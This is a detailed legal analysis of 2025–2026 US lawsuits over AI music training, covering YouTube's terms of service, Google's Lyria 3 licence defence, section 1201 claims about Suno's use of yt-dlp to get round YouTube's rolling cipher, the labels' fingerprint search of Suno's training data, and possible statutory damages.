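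Google (2026) sets out the usual test in its motion to dismiss the Lyria suit. To survive, a state-law claim must be about something other than reproducing, adapting, publishing, performing or displaying a work. An extra condition is not enough if copyright infringement already involves the same kind of condition.

Courts disagree about whether a broken promise makes a contract claim different from a copyright claim. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a man bought a telephone directory on CD-ROM under a licence that forbade commercial use, then sold access to the listings online. A federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the licence. It reasoned that, unlike copyright, a contract binds only those who agree to it, so the two rights are not equivalent. YouTube could make much the same argument against Suno.

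A federal appeals court in New York took the opposite view in 2022, in a case brought by Genius, the lyrics site on Suno's list. Genius had accused Google of breaching its terms of service by showing lyrics copied from its pages in search results. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court rejected its contract claim as a copyright claim in substance. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. The decision makes it hard for Genius to bring a similar claim against Suno in New York, but courts elsewhere don't have to follow it.

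*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) is closer still to YouTube's position. X, formerly Twitter, sued Bright Data for scraping public posts and selling them, and Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed the case that May. Under X's terms, users own their posts and X has only a non-exclusive licence. Alsup reasoned that if X could forbid others to copy the posts, it would be running a private copyright system over works it did not own, without the limits that Congress had set, such as fair use. He rejected X's separate claims about access to its servers because X had not plausibly alleged that the scraping did any real harm, a gap that better evidence could fill.

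YouTube's terms look very similar. Uploaders keep ownership and grant YouTube a non-exclusive licence. Disputes over the terms have to go to courts in Santa Clara County, California, where the federal court is in the same district as Judge Alsup's. Another judge in the district would not have to follow his decision, but would certainly read it.

YouTube's best reply is that the music's owners also object to the copying. A contract arguably interferes with copyright if it stops people from copying posts that their authors may be happy to share, but it interferes much less if it stops Suno from copying songs whose owners are suing it over the same copies. Suno would answer that if its copying is fair use, the owners have no right to stop it either, and YouTube can't give them one through its terms of service.

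I think Suno's answer is the stronger one for the download ban, which is about copying and little else.

YouTube has a better chance of enforcing its ban on automated access, because the ban concerns how Suno used its servers, but it might have to show that Suno harmed those servers. In 2017 YouTube announced that people were watching a billion hours of video a day. At that rate, viewers would watch the equivalent of Suno's two YouTube datasets, about 266,000 hours in total, in 23 seconds.

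The contract claim also matters most if Suno wins on fair use, because YouTube's terms might then be the only thing left that forbids the copying. The claim is also weakest in that case, because a court would have to let a website's contract prohibit what federal law allows. If Suno loses on fair use, the copyright owners can collect damages under copyright law without relying on the terms.

Suing Suno for breach of contract would be awkward for Google. Google won the Genius case, and in its motion in the Lyria suit it cites *X Corp. v. Bright Data* to argue that copyright law overrides most of the musicians' state-law claims. Those claims concern voices and consumer protection, so Google could sue Suno without flatly contradicting itself, but Suno could still quote the motion against it.

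### Google's own licence

The musicians filed a proposed class action against Google in federal court in Chicago in March 2026, alleging that it trained Lyria 3 on 44 million unlicensed clips from YouTube. Lyria 3, which Google launched in its Gemini app that February, turns a text prompt or an image into a 30-second track with vocals. The musicians include the singer-songwriter Sam Kogon, the composer Magnus Fiennes and members of the band Directrix, and all but one of them had previously sued Suno and its competitor Udio, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Google moves to dismiss indie artists' Lyria 3 AI training lawsuit*.

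Google asked the court on 8 June to dismiss the case. Its lead argument is that the musicians gave it permission when they uploaded their songs. Under YouTube's terms, an uploader grants a worldwide, royalty-free licence to "reproduce, distribute, prepare derivative works, display and perform" the content. The licence also covers the business of YouTube's "Affiliates", meaning the other companies in the Alphabet group. Google says the 2008 and 2012 versions had much the same wording, so it makes little difference when a musician joined.

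YouTube's terms can license Google and exclude Suno without contradiction, because uploaders give YouTube broad rights and other users very narrow ones, and everyone who uses the site promises YouTube not to scrape it. Suno was in the position of a viewer. If Google's reading is right, Google could train on a song a musician had uploaded, while Suno had no permission to save a copy.

The dispute is over what the licence covers. A company does not infringe copyright if its use "falls within the scope" of its licence. The US District Court for the Northern District of California applied this rule to another musician's suit in *Schneider v. YouTube, LLC* (2023). YouTube's licence covers use "in connection with the Service and YouTube's (and its successors' and Affiliates') business". Read literally, that includes almost anything Alphabet does, including selling a music generator. Google also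 cites rulings from 2020 and 2022 in which courts dismissed claims because of YouTube's terms, though both came before the release of ChatGPT and the wave of lawsuits over AI training.

The musicians reply that the platform's licences never expressly permitted generative AI training, according to Musosoup's *Google Tries to Dismiss Indie Artists' Lyria 3 AI Training Lawsuit*. The text gives them some support, because the only purpose the licence names is "promoting and redistributing part or all of the Service", which sounds like running a video site. Courts also tend to read an unclear contract against the company that wrote it. But the terms introduce that purpose with "including", which they define as "including but not limited to", so the example does not limit the licence much.

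They also think it unfair that they uploaded songs for fans to hear and Google may have used those songs, without paying, to build something that competes with them. Complete Music Update's *Google says any music uploaded to YouTube is fair game* pointed out that the standard terms mainly affect people who upload directly. Labels and distributors have negotiated their own deals with YouTube, which presumably give Google narrower rights. Many independent musicians have a distributor deliver their recordings to YouTube Music but upload their videos themselves, which could bring the same song under the broader licence.

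The musicians also can't easily find out whether Google used their work, whereas Suno's critics have a court admission and material from a hacker. Google calls the musicians' case an "unsupported hypothesis" because they infer the training only from the fact that their songs were on YouTube at the time. Google has confirmed using YouTube material for Gemini and its video model Veo, but not for Lyria 3, according to Antipov's *Загрузил песню на YouTube* (2026), published on the Russian site SecurityLab. Ferra.ru's *Google использовала песни с YouTube для обучения ИИ* (2026) reports that Google declined to comment when reporters asked whether YouTube videos train Lyria. Complete Music Update complained that Google was keeping its training data secret and then using that secrecy as a defence.

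A win for Google could affect Suno later, though it would not give Suno a licence. The licence uploaders grant YouTube is "sublicensable", so on Google's reading YouTube might be able to sell AI companies the right to train on directly uploaded songs without asking the musicians. There is no sign that YouTube has offered this to Suno. As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on Google's motion.

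## Is getting round YouTube's download protection illegal in itself?

US courts have not settled this yet. During 2026, federal judges in Massachusetts, New York and California let at least eight claims about YouTube downloads go ahead, two of them against Suno. But at this stage, judges assume that the plaintiff's version of the facts is true. The answer depends partly on how YouTube's protection works, which no plaintiff has had to prove yet.

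Commentators thought the leak could hurt Suno in court mainly because getting round YouTube's download protection may be illegal in itself. Music Business Worldwide wrote in its headline that the code was "potentially strengthening UMG and Sony's legal case". Fair use is a defence to copying, but the labels say it does not excuse getting round technical protection to make the copies. If they are right, Suno could persuade a court that training on songs is fair use and still owe damages for how it obtained them.

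### What section 1201 forbids

Section 1201 treats measures that control access to a work, such as a password, differently from measures that control copying, such as software that lets people read an e-book but not copy it.

| | Measure that controls access | Measure that controls copying |
|---|---|---|
| Getting round it yourself | Illegal | Not illegal under section 1201 |
| Supplying tools to get round it | Illegal | Illegal |

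Congress deliberately didn't ban bypassing copy controls. People who make fair use of a work usually have to copy some of it, and a ban would have stopped many of them.

Suno used a ripping tool but is not accused of supplying one, so its liability under section 1201 depends on whether YouTube's rolling cipher controls access or only copying. If the cipher controls access, Suno probably broke the law each time it got round the cipher. If it controls only copying, Suno did nothing that section 1201 forbids, and the labels have to rely on their infringement claims.

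Under the statute, a measure controls access to a work if, "in the ordinary course of its operation", it requires "the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. Circumventing the measure means descrambling or decrypting the work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing or disabling the measure, without the owner's authority.

The labels want up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, and the statutory minimum is $200. If Suno downloaded all 61,026 of the labels' recordings in its training data from YouTube, and each download counted as one act, the damages would be between $12 million and $153 million. The maximum for infringing the same recordings is more than $9 billion, so circumvention is a small part of what Suno could owe if it loses on everything, and the claim matters most if Suno wins on fair use.

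The same calculation for the two million clips in the leaked "youtube_music" file gives roughly $400 million to $5 billion, but only if the owners of all the clips sued and won. The statute also doesn't define an "act", so a court might not count each song as a separate one.

### Free to play, but locked?

According to Saylor's *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint* (2026), by the judge in the labels' Massachusetts case, the labels say each YouTube video has two web addresses. Viewers see the address of the page that contains the video player, but not the address of the underlying file, which YouTube encrypts with a periodically changing formula called the rolling cipher. The labels say Suno used yt-dlp to get round it.

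Suno has admitted using yt-dlp, most recently on 20 October in its answer to a second suit by the labels, but it denies that the downloading was unlawful. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026), an item on a site that tracks AI copyright cases, summarises the filing.

Suno mainly argues that the cipher can't be controlling access to the labels' songs, because anyone can play them on YouTube for free without getting round anything. On this view, the cipher only stops people from keeping a copy. The labels' own wording partly supports this. In the complaint they proposed in September 2025, they accused Suno of circumventing measures "designed specifically to prevent such unauthorized copying", which sounds like a copy control. In their parallel case against Suno's competitor Udio, the labels answered that one measure can control both access and copying.

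Apple (2026) made Suno's argument more fully in July, when it asked a California court to dismiss a suit by YouTube creators. It compared an access control to an opaque box around a painting, and a copy control to a glass box that lets museum visitors see the painting but not photocopy it. Apple says YouTube's measures are at most copy controls.

Apple also found good evidence of what Congress intended. In 1997 Marybeth Peters, then head of the US Copyright Office, told a House committee that the copying provision might cover "a technology that blocks users from downloading copies". In *Lexmark v. Static Control* in 2004, a federal appeals court in Cincinnati gave the similar example of streaming media that people can watch but can't download permanently. Both descriptions closely fit YouTube, which did not exist yet.

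Apple's other arguments are weaker. It says the cipher encrypts only a file's address and leaves the file unprotected. But the statute covers any "process" people need in order to reach a work, and hiding the work's location could be enough. Apple also says it did nothing to the measures comparable to breaking a lock, because the creators accuse it of using links and tokens that YouTube accepted as valid. Whether that's true depends on how the downloading worked, which a judge can't determine from a complaint.

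### The Massachusetts rulings

The first ruling on Suno, on 18 August 2026, was on the labels' request to add the circumvention claim to their existing suit. Suno objected that the claim was bound to fail. Saylor assessed that objection by the standard he would have used for a motion to dismiss, and rejected it.

He relied mainly on cases about DVDs. Film studios encrypted their discs and gave the keys to the makers of licensed players. A company called VidAngel used other software to decrypt discs and copy the films. It argued that the encryption did not control access because anyone could watch a disc on an ordinary player. In 2017 a federal appeals court in California disagreed, ruling that VidAngel's freedom to use a licensed player did not entitle it to decrypt the disc some other way.

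Whitford (2025), in *Suno AI says US DVD case law doesn't support YouTube stream-ripping claims*, reported in October 2025 that Suno had argued YouTube was different because DVD encryption actually kept people out, whereas YouTube plays its videos to everyone. Saylor was not persuaded. He wrote that, on Suno's reasoning, DVD encryption would stop being an access control if the studios gave out a free player with every disc. The labels' complaint describes only one authorised route to the songs, through YouTube's player, and it doesn't matter how easy that route is.

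The labels' best answer to Apple's glass box analogy is the comparison with DVDs. People who watch a DVD can see the whole film, just as people on YouTube can hear the whole song, and courts have still treated DVD encryption as an access control. But the evidence about what Congress meant is still a problem for the labels. Saylor relied on *Lexmark* for a different point and did not discuss its remark about streaming.

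Saylor read *Lexmark* to mean that a measure does not control access if people can easily reach the work without meeting it. The judges in that case compared this to locking the back door of a house whose front door has no lock. Saylor saw no suggestion that people could readily reach the songs on YouTube except through its player. But he had to infer that the player itself goes through the cipher, because the complaint does not explain how it works. If the player turned out not to need the cipher, Suno would have an argument under *Lexmark* that the cipher does not control access.

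If yt-dlp gets files by the same process as YouTube's player, Suno could also argue that using it is not circumvention. In a 2004 New York case, a company got into a competitor's website with someone else's password. The judge held that this was not circumvention, because the company had used the password system in the normal way, only without permission. The labels would reply that VidAngel also claimed it was authorised to get past the protection, and lost because only licensed players were. Saylor also left this question open, since yt-dlp might use an authorised process, bypass the cipher or fall into "a gray area in between".

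On 20 August, two days after the ruling in the labels' case, the same judge rejected Suno's motion to dismiss another circumvention claim. The country musician Tony Justice and two companies connected with him had made the claim in a proposed class action for independent artists. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist's proposed class action against Suno* reported that the judge pointed to his decision in the labels' case. Because one judge made both rulings in the same week, and the second followed the first, they are not much more evidence than a single ruling would be.

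### YouTube's intentions, standing and fair use

In its October answer, Suno also disputes what YouTube intended its technology to do. This probably won't matter much by itself, because an access control is defined by how it operates, whatever its designers intended. The RIAA has taken that position in another case. Both sides will need evidence about how the cipher operates.

Suno also argues that the labels lack standing, meaning the right to bring this claim. It says they fail both the constitutional test, which requires a real injury, and the statutory test, which lets "any person injured by a violation" sue. PayAuthors lists this defence without the reasoning. Suno would presumably argue that the cipher belongs to YouTube, so bypassing it could only have wronged YouTube.

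This looks like one of Suno's weaker defences. The statute defines circumvention as acting without the copyright owner's authority, so it was plainly written with copyright owners in mind, and the labels can argue that Suno took copies they would have charged for. In October a California judge found that YouTube creators had plausibly alleged harm from similar conduct by ByteDance, TikTok's owner, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*.

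The labels treat circumvention as a separate wrong, but fair use could still matter because US appeals courts disagree about whether circumvention has to be connected to copyright infringement to be illegal. The federal appeals court that mainly hears patent cases required a connection in 2004, in a dispute over garage door openers. The one for California and other western states held in 2010 that no connection is needed. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a law firm's note on a scraping case, describes a judge who declined to choose between the two views.

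The appeals court that covers Massachusetts has not interpreted this part of section 1201. If it required circumvention to be connected to infringement, a fair use win for Suno would probably defeat the circumvention claim too. That requirement would remove most of the claim's value to the labels.

The labels argued in their brief against Udio, *Record co response to Udio motion to dismiss* (2025), that it does not matter why a defendant circumvented an access control, and that their reading of the law does not eliminate fair use. The second point has some support from a 2001 DVD case, in which a federal appeals court in New York held that fair use does not guarantee the right to copy a work by one's preferred method. Suno could have bought the recordings and made its training copies from those, though doing so for tens of millions of songs would have been expensive and slow.

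### Yout v. RIAA

A case about YouTube ripping has been before a New York appeals court for more than three years. Yout runs a website that lets people save YouTube videos as files. The RIAA sent Google notices that removed many of Yout's links from search results, so Yout sued in Connecticut in 2020, asking for a declaration that its service was legal. In 2022 the district court ruled that Yout had failed to show that it doesn't circumvent YouTube's protection, which it had to do because it was the one asking for the declaration. The court did not hold a trial on how the cipher works.

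Yout appealed in 2023, with support from the digital rights group EFF and the code-hosting site GitHub. The appeals court heard the case on 5 February 2024, and one judge spoke of "big stakes", according to Law360's *Yout LLC v. Recording Industry Association of America, Inc*.

Suno and Udio joined the argument in October 2025, a month after the labels first tried to add the circumvention claim against Suno. Their *Brief for Amici Curiae Suno, Inc. and Uncharted Labs, Inc* (2025) formally supports neither party, but in it they argue that the Connecticut court confused access controls with copy controls, which is also their defence in their own cases. Van der Sar reported in *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers* (2025) that Yout wholeheartedly agreed with them.

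Yout also cited a July 2025 ruling about a news app whose bots had stripped the paywall code from newspaper articles. The judge found no circumvention, because the newspaper's server had sent the bots the full text anyway. The comparison holds only if YouTube also sends everyone the file, and the RIAA says it does not. The RIAA argues that YouTube gives anyone who presses play a "performance" of a song, but not the "work", which the RIAA equates with the file.

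That distinction seems less convincing than the DVD comparison. In copyright law, the work is the song or recording, and a file is only a copy of it, as Apple pointed out in its own case. Section 1201 protects access to works, and someone who has listened to a whole recording has surely had access to it in the ordinary sense, even without the file.

If a court ruled against Suno and Udio on this point, they could still argue fair use against the infringement claims, where most of the money is, but that defence might not save them from separate damages for circumvention. Van der Sar went too far in writing that such a ruling would in effect end their fair use defence for anything they took from YouTube.

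The appeal was still pending in April 2026, and the court does not appear to have decided it by early December, 34 months after the hearing. A decision would bind the judge in Udio's New York case but not Saylor in Massachusetts, although he would take it seriously. Unlike Suno, Yout supplies a ripping tool, which can be illegal even if the cipher only controls copying. The judges could therefore rule against Yout without rejecting Suno's main defence.

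Udio lost its own motion to dismiss on 15 April. Hellerstein (2026), in *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, found the labels' claim plausible but declined to classify the cipher, because the complaint did not explain well enough how the cipher works. Udio can raise the argument again once there is evidence. Whitford (2026), in *Sustained YouTube scraping claim in US a boost for creators*, called the ruling encouraging for creators but noted that the *Yout* appeal could still settle whether such claims are viable.

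### The YouTube creators' suits

YouTube creators have brought the same kind of claim against much larger companies. Ted Entertainment, which runs the comedy channel h3h3 Productions, has sued Meta, Nvidia, ByteDance, Snap, OpenAI, Apple and Amazon since late 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *Ted Entertainment Sues OpenAI Apple Amazon DMCA 2026*. It and its fellow plaintiffs, including the makers of two golf channels, say the companies downloaded millions of YouTube videos to train AI models.

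In the Apple case, the creators sued only for circumvention, not infringement, probably because of copyright registration. US creators normally have to register a work with the Copyright Office before they can sue over copying, and few YouTubers register their videos. Courts have generally not required registration for circumvention claims under section 1201. Many independent musicians don't register their work either, so how the creators fare in court matters to them too.

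The rulings so far have favoured the plaintiffs. A Los Angeles judge let the case against Snap proceed on 19 August, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026). The ByteDance ruling followed on 2 October, and Apple lost its motion to dismiss a week later, according to MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026). By early November, a New York judge had ruled against the video-generation company Runway in a similar class action, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*. OpenAI's motion is due for a hearing on 17 December.

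In *Cordova v. Huneault*, early in 2026, one YouTuber accused another of ripping clips for use in other videos. Virginia DeMarchi, a magistrate judge in California, found that YouTube's cipher counts as an access control even though the public can watch the videos freely, according to Slashdot's *Court Rules That Ripping YouTube Clips Can Violate the DMCA*. She too was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so nobody had yet tested the technical claims with evidence.

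Not every attempt to keep bots out counts as a lock. In December 2025 a New York judge held that OpenAI had not circumvented a lock by ignoring robots.txt, a file that asks bots to stay away but does not block them. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025) described this as a first in AI copyright litigation.

Systems that detect and block bots are harder to classify, and plaintiffs have had mixed results in suits over bypassing them. Reddit sued SerpApi for scraping Reddit posts out of Google's search results. The judge let the claim proceed, partly because Reddit alleged that SerpApi had used proxies to get past Google's bot detection. Google also sued SerpApi under section 1201 for scraping its search engine. Another judge dismissed that suit in July 2026, though Google may file it again, according to Masnick and Dark Helmet's *dmca 1201* (2026), a page of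 posts from the blog Techdirt.

### What the leaked code adds

The labels had known since May 2025 that Suno downloaded audio from YouTube, so the leak added nothing on that point. Saylor did not mention the leaked code in his August order, and he would very probably have made the same decision without the leak.

The leaked code also seems unlikely to settle the questions he left open, which concern how YouTube's player and yt-dlp work. Anyone can read yt-dlp's source code, and YouTube's engineers know how the player works. The labels can also demand Suno's files through the court, which would be better evidence than a news report about stolen ones.

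The proxies are the most useful new detail. The labels' claim is about the cipher, but the creators suing Apple say YouTube also limits and blocks internet addresses that make too many requests. They argue that switching between addresses to avoid those limits is also circumvention, and the Reddit ruling gives them some support. Apple replies that a request from a new address merely complies with YouTube's rules, like any other visitor's. The music company Reservoir has already used the detail about proxies in a suit against Suno. Its complaint combines Suno's admission about yt-dlp with an allegation about Bright Data's tools, according to PayAuthors' *Reservoir also sues Suno over 1,050 compositions* (2026).

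Proxies could also affect damages. A judge can award $200 to $2,500 per act, and a company that disguised where its requests came from would find it harder to argue for the minimum. Suno might answer that companies use proxies for many ordinary reasons, including speed. Notes in the code, if there are any, might show why the programmers chose proxies.

Together, the leak and Suno's admission are much more valuable to people without access to the labels' evidence. Amazon has called the creators' case against it "entirely speculative" because they have not linked the company to certain datasets, according to Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'*. Musicians suing Suno don't have to guess whether it downloaded music from YouTube, but they still have to show that it took their own songs, and the published comments do not list any titles.

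The leak may also help musicians who sue late. Copyright claims normally have a three-year limit, and the oldest downloads could date from 2023. Many courts count the three years from when the owner discovered the violation or should have discovered it. Independent musicians could argue that they had no reason to suspect Suno of ripping YouTube until July 2026. Even if a court expected them to have noticed the labels' accusation in September 2025, they would have until September 2028.

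The code could matter more for Deezer and Pond5 than for YouTube, although it is still unclear how Suno got their audio. If Suno got round a login to reach full tracks, the argument about free viewing would not help it, because a password is a standard example of an access control. If it saved the songs through an ordinary account, the login itself would not support a circumvention claim, because using a valid password is not circumvention.

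## How did Universal and Sony respond?

Universal and Sony responded in court, mostly without using the leak. Music Business Worldwide's report on the leaked code quoted the RIAA only from the lawsuit, and later coverage of the labels' filings doesn't quote any statement from July. The two companies filed an amended complaint against Suno on 25 August and a second suit, over 60,202 more recordings, on 18 September. They would very probably have filed both even if nobody had hacked Suno, because the amended complaint followed a draft from September 2025 and the new recordings came from a search of Suno's training data that ended in January 2026.

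UMG Recordings' *First Amended Complaint* (2026) does not mention the hacked code. Its account of the YouTube downloads cites Suno's written answers to the labels' questions and a September 2025 Billboard report about evidence from a music publishers' confederation. The omission is weak evidence of how useful the labels found the leak, because they seem to have filed a year-old draft with few changes. The complaint still gives Suno's value as about $500 million, although investors had valued the company at $5.4 billion in June.

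The labels wrote the second complaint after the leak, so they could have cited it. According to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026), they rely on what they learned in discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over evidence, and on Suno's 2024 admission about "tens of millions" of recordings. PayAuthors' summary doesn't mention the leaked code, but it does mention Deezer's finding that AI songs had passed half of daily uploads. The labels are using Deezer's July announcement against Suno even though it didn't mention Suno's scraping.

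The leak gave the labels a possible new defendant, Bright Data, whose proxies appear in the leaked code. In their amended complaint, the labels also sue ten unnamed "John Does" who may have helped Suno by "providing necessary tools and resources", which could describe Bright Data. Other plaintiffs have sued Bright Data along with Suno, but PayAuthors lists only Suno as a defendant in the labels' second suit.

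### How the labels searched Suno's training data

When the labels first sued in June 2024, they had to infer Suno's training data from its output. They entered descriptions of famous recordings together with the original lyrics, and got 29 songs in the style of "Johnny B. Goode" and ten resembling "Rock Around the Clock". The prompt "70s pop" produced "Prancing Queen", and the labels said even a devoted ABBA fan would have trouble telling its vocals from the band's. Another song opened with the audio signature of the producer CashMoneyAP, whom the prompt had not mentioned.

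The producer's signature is probably the strongest of this evidence. Giving a model the lyrics of a well-known song pushes it towards the melody, which it could have learned from a cover version. It is much harder to explain how Suno's model could reproduce the signature without training on recordings that contain it.

Discovery gave the labels access to the audio files themselves, and they used Audible Magic, an audio fingerprinting service, to identify the recordings. Fingerprinting software reduces a recording to a compact description of its sound and compares that with a database of known recordings. It can usually recognise a recording after someone has compressed it or changed the file format. A cover version has a different fingerprint, so a match identifies a particular recording as well as the song.

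According to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony seek to add over 61k recordings to Suno lawsuit*, the labels' experts first made a fingerprint of every audio file in Suno's training data. They did this in a secure room at the office of Suno's lawyers, over two visits totaling two full weeks. They then sent the fingerprints to Audible Magic, which looked for matches.

Suno agreed to the first stage in June 2025 but withdrew its consent on 8 July, citing unresolved disputes about the second. At a hearing on 31 July, Magistrate Judge Paul Levenson was sceptical of Suno's security concerns and suggested a compromise. The two sides reached an agreement in October, and the labels' experts started work in a secure room on 3 November. Three weeks later a hacker got into Suno through an employee's malware infection. Nothing connects the hack to the experts' work.

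The labels had their final results on 15 January 2026, six months before the public learned of the leak. They said the search had found "millions" of their recordings. UMG Recordings' *[Proposed] Second Amended Complaint* (2026) also gives the total number of audio files Suno collected, but that number is blacked out in the public version.

The labels then chose 61,026 recordings to sue over. Sony's staff looked for works they believed were registered with the US Copyright Office, collected their registration certificates, and compared each recording's identification code with the matches. Universal started from lists it had used in earlier lawsuits, confirmed its rights by hand and consulted artists' representatives. The 61,026 are therefore the recordings whose paperwork the labels could check in a few months. The labels say they could have claimed many more.

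A fingerprint match can show that Suno had a certain recording, but not whether the file came from YouTube, Deezer or somewhere else. The comments in the leaked code list sources but no recordings.

### From 560 recordings to a second lawsuit

The original complaint covered 560 recordings. On 21 May 2026, Universal and Sony asked Judge Saylor to let them add 61,026 more. Warner had settled with Suno in November 2025 and formally left the case in January 2026.

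Suno objected on 4 June. Its lawyers wrote that big music companies routinely sue over a few "representative" works, let the case run for years and then expand the list enormously. They said Suno was entitled to a timely ruling on fair use after two years of discovery. The labels had anticipated this objection in their May request, blaming any delay on Suno's refusal to hand over its data. They had also proposed that Saylor decide fair use first and leave ownership of the new recordings until later, which was a reasonable way to meet most of Suno's objection.

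A New York ruling then helped Suno. On 29 June, Judge Hellerstein refused to let Sony add 30,442 recordings to the 333 in its suit against Udio, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future of AI*. He wrote that Sony had every right to sue over them, but not necessarily in that lawsuit. Suno sent the decision to Saylor three days later.

Judge Saylor refused the labels' request to add 61,026 works to their suit on 18 August, the same day he allowed their circumvention claim. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube* reported that he accepted that "the magnitude of the alleged infringement is not a defense", but thought the additions would obviously make the case slower and more complex. He pointed out that the labels could file a separate suit, which would probably be assigned to him. *UMG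 Recordings denied bid to add 61,026 additional works to 1st suit* (2026), a post on the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, described this as the less unappealing of the judge's two options.

Universal and Sony filed a new suit against Suno a month later. Sony had already filed a new suit against Udio over 30,117 recordings after Hellerstein's ruling, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again*.

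The plaintiffs in the second Suno case are two Universal companies, Sony Music Entertainment and nine Sony affiliates. They make three claims. The first two are for copying recordings, one for those made before 15 February 1972, which a different part of US law protects, and one for later recordings. The third is for getting round YouTube's download protection. The plaintiffs' list of recordings is 824 shorter than the one from May. Some of the missing recordings may be among the 560 in the first suit, and the labels may have dropped others because of doubts about the paperwork.

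Saylor's ruling was a smaller victory for Suno than it looked. The first suit can now proceed to a decision on fair use without the extra recordings. But the second suit is before the same judge and involves mostly the same parties and the same kind of copying, so whoever wins on fair use in the first suit will be in a very strong position in the second.

### The complaint about v6

The second suit also challenges v6, the model that Suno released on 9 September and presented as trained on licensed music. Suno has said that v6 also learned from how people used its service. According to Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026), Universal and Sony take this to include songs that Suno's older models generated and data on which songs users preferred. They say Suno built the older models by copying their recordings, and argue that v6 benefits from that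 copying. *唱片巨頭再告 Suno AI 侵權 批其新模型為「毒樹之果」* (葉, 2026), published by the Taiwanese outlet SunMedia, reports that they call v6 the "fruit of the poisonous tree" and accuse Suno of laundering.

The phrase comes from criminal procedure, where it describes evidence that police found through an illegal search. US copyright law has no such general rule. To prove that v6 infringes, the labels would normally need to show that Suno copied their recordings in making it. Training on an older model's songs copies those songs, and US law lets a new recording imitate the sound of an old one. The labels also said in the August complaint that they weren't currently claiming that Suno's songs infringe.

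The argument could help the labels more when the court decides on remedies. If Suno loses over its older models, the labels could say that some of the profits from v6 come from that infringement, or that an injunction covering only the retired models would achieve nothing. Suno says the accusations are factually and legally wrong, and that it trained v6 on its partners' licensed content, its users' creations and preferences, and its own team's accumulated work. The "accumulated work" may matter a lot, since it could include parts of the older models.

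In the first suit, the labels are asking the court to stop Suno from infringing their recordings and bypassing YouTube's protection. They don't specifically ask it to order Suno to delete its models, but they do request whatever relief is "necessary to prevent or restrain infringement", which a judge could read broadly. They are also seeking an injunction in the second suit, according to Le Fil IA's *Suno veut faire la paix avec l’industrie musicale* (2026).

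### What Suno could owe

US copyright owners can choose statutory damages, which a court sets per work, instead of damages for their proven loss. The maximum is $150,000 for each work a defendant wilfully infringed. That comes to $84 million for the 560 recordings in the first suit and $9.03 billion for the 60,202 in the second. The second figure is about 1.7 times the value investors put on Suno in June.

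The labels would get the full $9.03 billion only if they won on every recording, proved that Suno infringed wilfully, and persuaded a jury to award the maximum each time. If the infringement was not wilful, the limit is $30,000 per work, and the normal minimum is $750. The table applies these amounts, and those from two earlier cases, to the 60,202 recordings.

| Basis | Per work | For 60,202 recordings |
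|---|---|---|
| Normal minimum | $750 | $45 million |
| Anthropic's settlement over pirated books | about $3,000 | $181 million |
| Jury award against Joel Tenenbaum, 2009 | $22,500 | $1.35 billion |
| Maximum without wilful infringement | $30,000 | $1.81 billion |
| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $9.03 billion |

The major labels sued Tenenbaum, a student, in Massachusetts for sharing 30 songs online. The jury found that he had infringed wilfully and awarded $675,000, or $22,500 a song, which the appeals court upheld in 2013. His case is a warning to Suno because he had made no money from the songs. At the same rate, 60,000 works would come to $1.35 billion, but a jury might not apply that rate to so many works, and an award that large would certainly face an appeal.

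Whether Suno acted wilfully is likely to be a major dispute. The labels quote Antonio Rodriguez, an early investor, who called lawsuits from labels "the risk we had to underwrite" and said he probably wouldn't have invested if Suno had started out with licences. His comments show that Suno's backers expected lawsuits, but they don't prove that Suno thought it would lose. A company that honestly and reasonably believed its copying was fair use has a good argument that it did not infringe wilfully.

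The total could shrink before a jury considers it. Statutory damages generally require the owner to have registered the work before the infringement began, and Suno is challenging the registrations. Some courts also count a whole album as one work. The appeals court for Massachusetts has been more favorable to owners. It asks whether each part has its own economic value, and a song that people can buy or stream separately clearly does.

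The total could also grow, since the labels say they found millions of their recordings. Every million more registered recordings would add $150 billion to the theoretical maximum. CMU (2026), a newsletter on the music business, noted that damages for all the music Suno and Udio used could reach trillions, and that rights holders use this risk to push AI companies to buy licences. The $9 billion seems most realistic as a source of this pressure. Universal and Sony could never collect it from Suno, but the threat of even a fifth of it gives Suno a strong reason to settle.

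### Suno's answer

Suno answered the second complaint on 20 October. Its first defence is again fair use, according to PayAuthors. Suno also says it does not know whether the labels own the 60,202 recordings. The response is routine, but it makes the labels prove they own each recording, which is a lot of work for that many. Old recording contracts can be unclear, and some artists have a right to reclaim their recordings after 35 years.

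Suno also raises smaller defences, including that it had a licence, that it copied too little to matter and that some claims were filed too late. It also pleads innocent infringement, which can lower the minimum statutory damages to $200 per work if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing. This will be hard to prove, because the labels say their YouTube uploads carry a copyright notice, and Suno told the court in 2024 that its training data presumably included their recordings.

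The more ambitious defence is copyright misuse. A court can refuse to enforce a copyright while its owner is using it to control something the copyright doesn't cover. In the leading case, from 1990, a software company made customers promise not to develop competing programs for 99 years. An appeals court in Virginia refused to enforce the company's copyright, even against a competitor that had not made that promise.

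Suno says the labels are trying to extend a monopoly over music. It has argued this from the start, and by 1 August 2024 it and Udio were predicting that this misuse would defeat the labels' suits, according to Law360's *UMG Recordings, Inc. et al v. Suno, Inc. et al*. Suno also pleads unclean hands, a rule that stops courts from granting certain kinds of relief, such as an injunction, to a party that has behaved improperly in the same matter.

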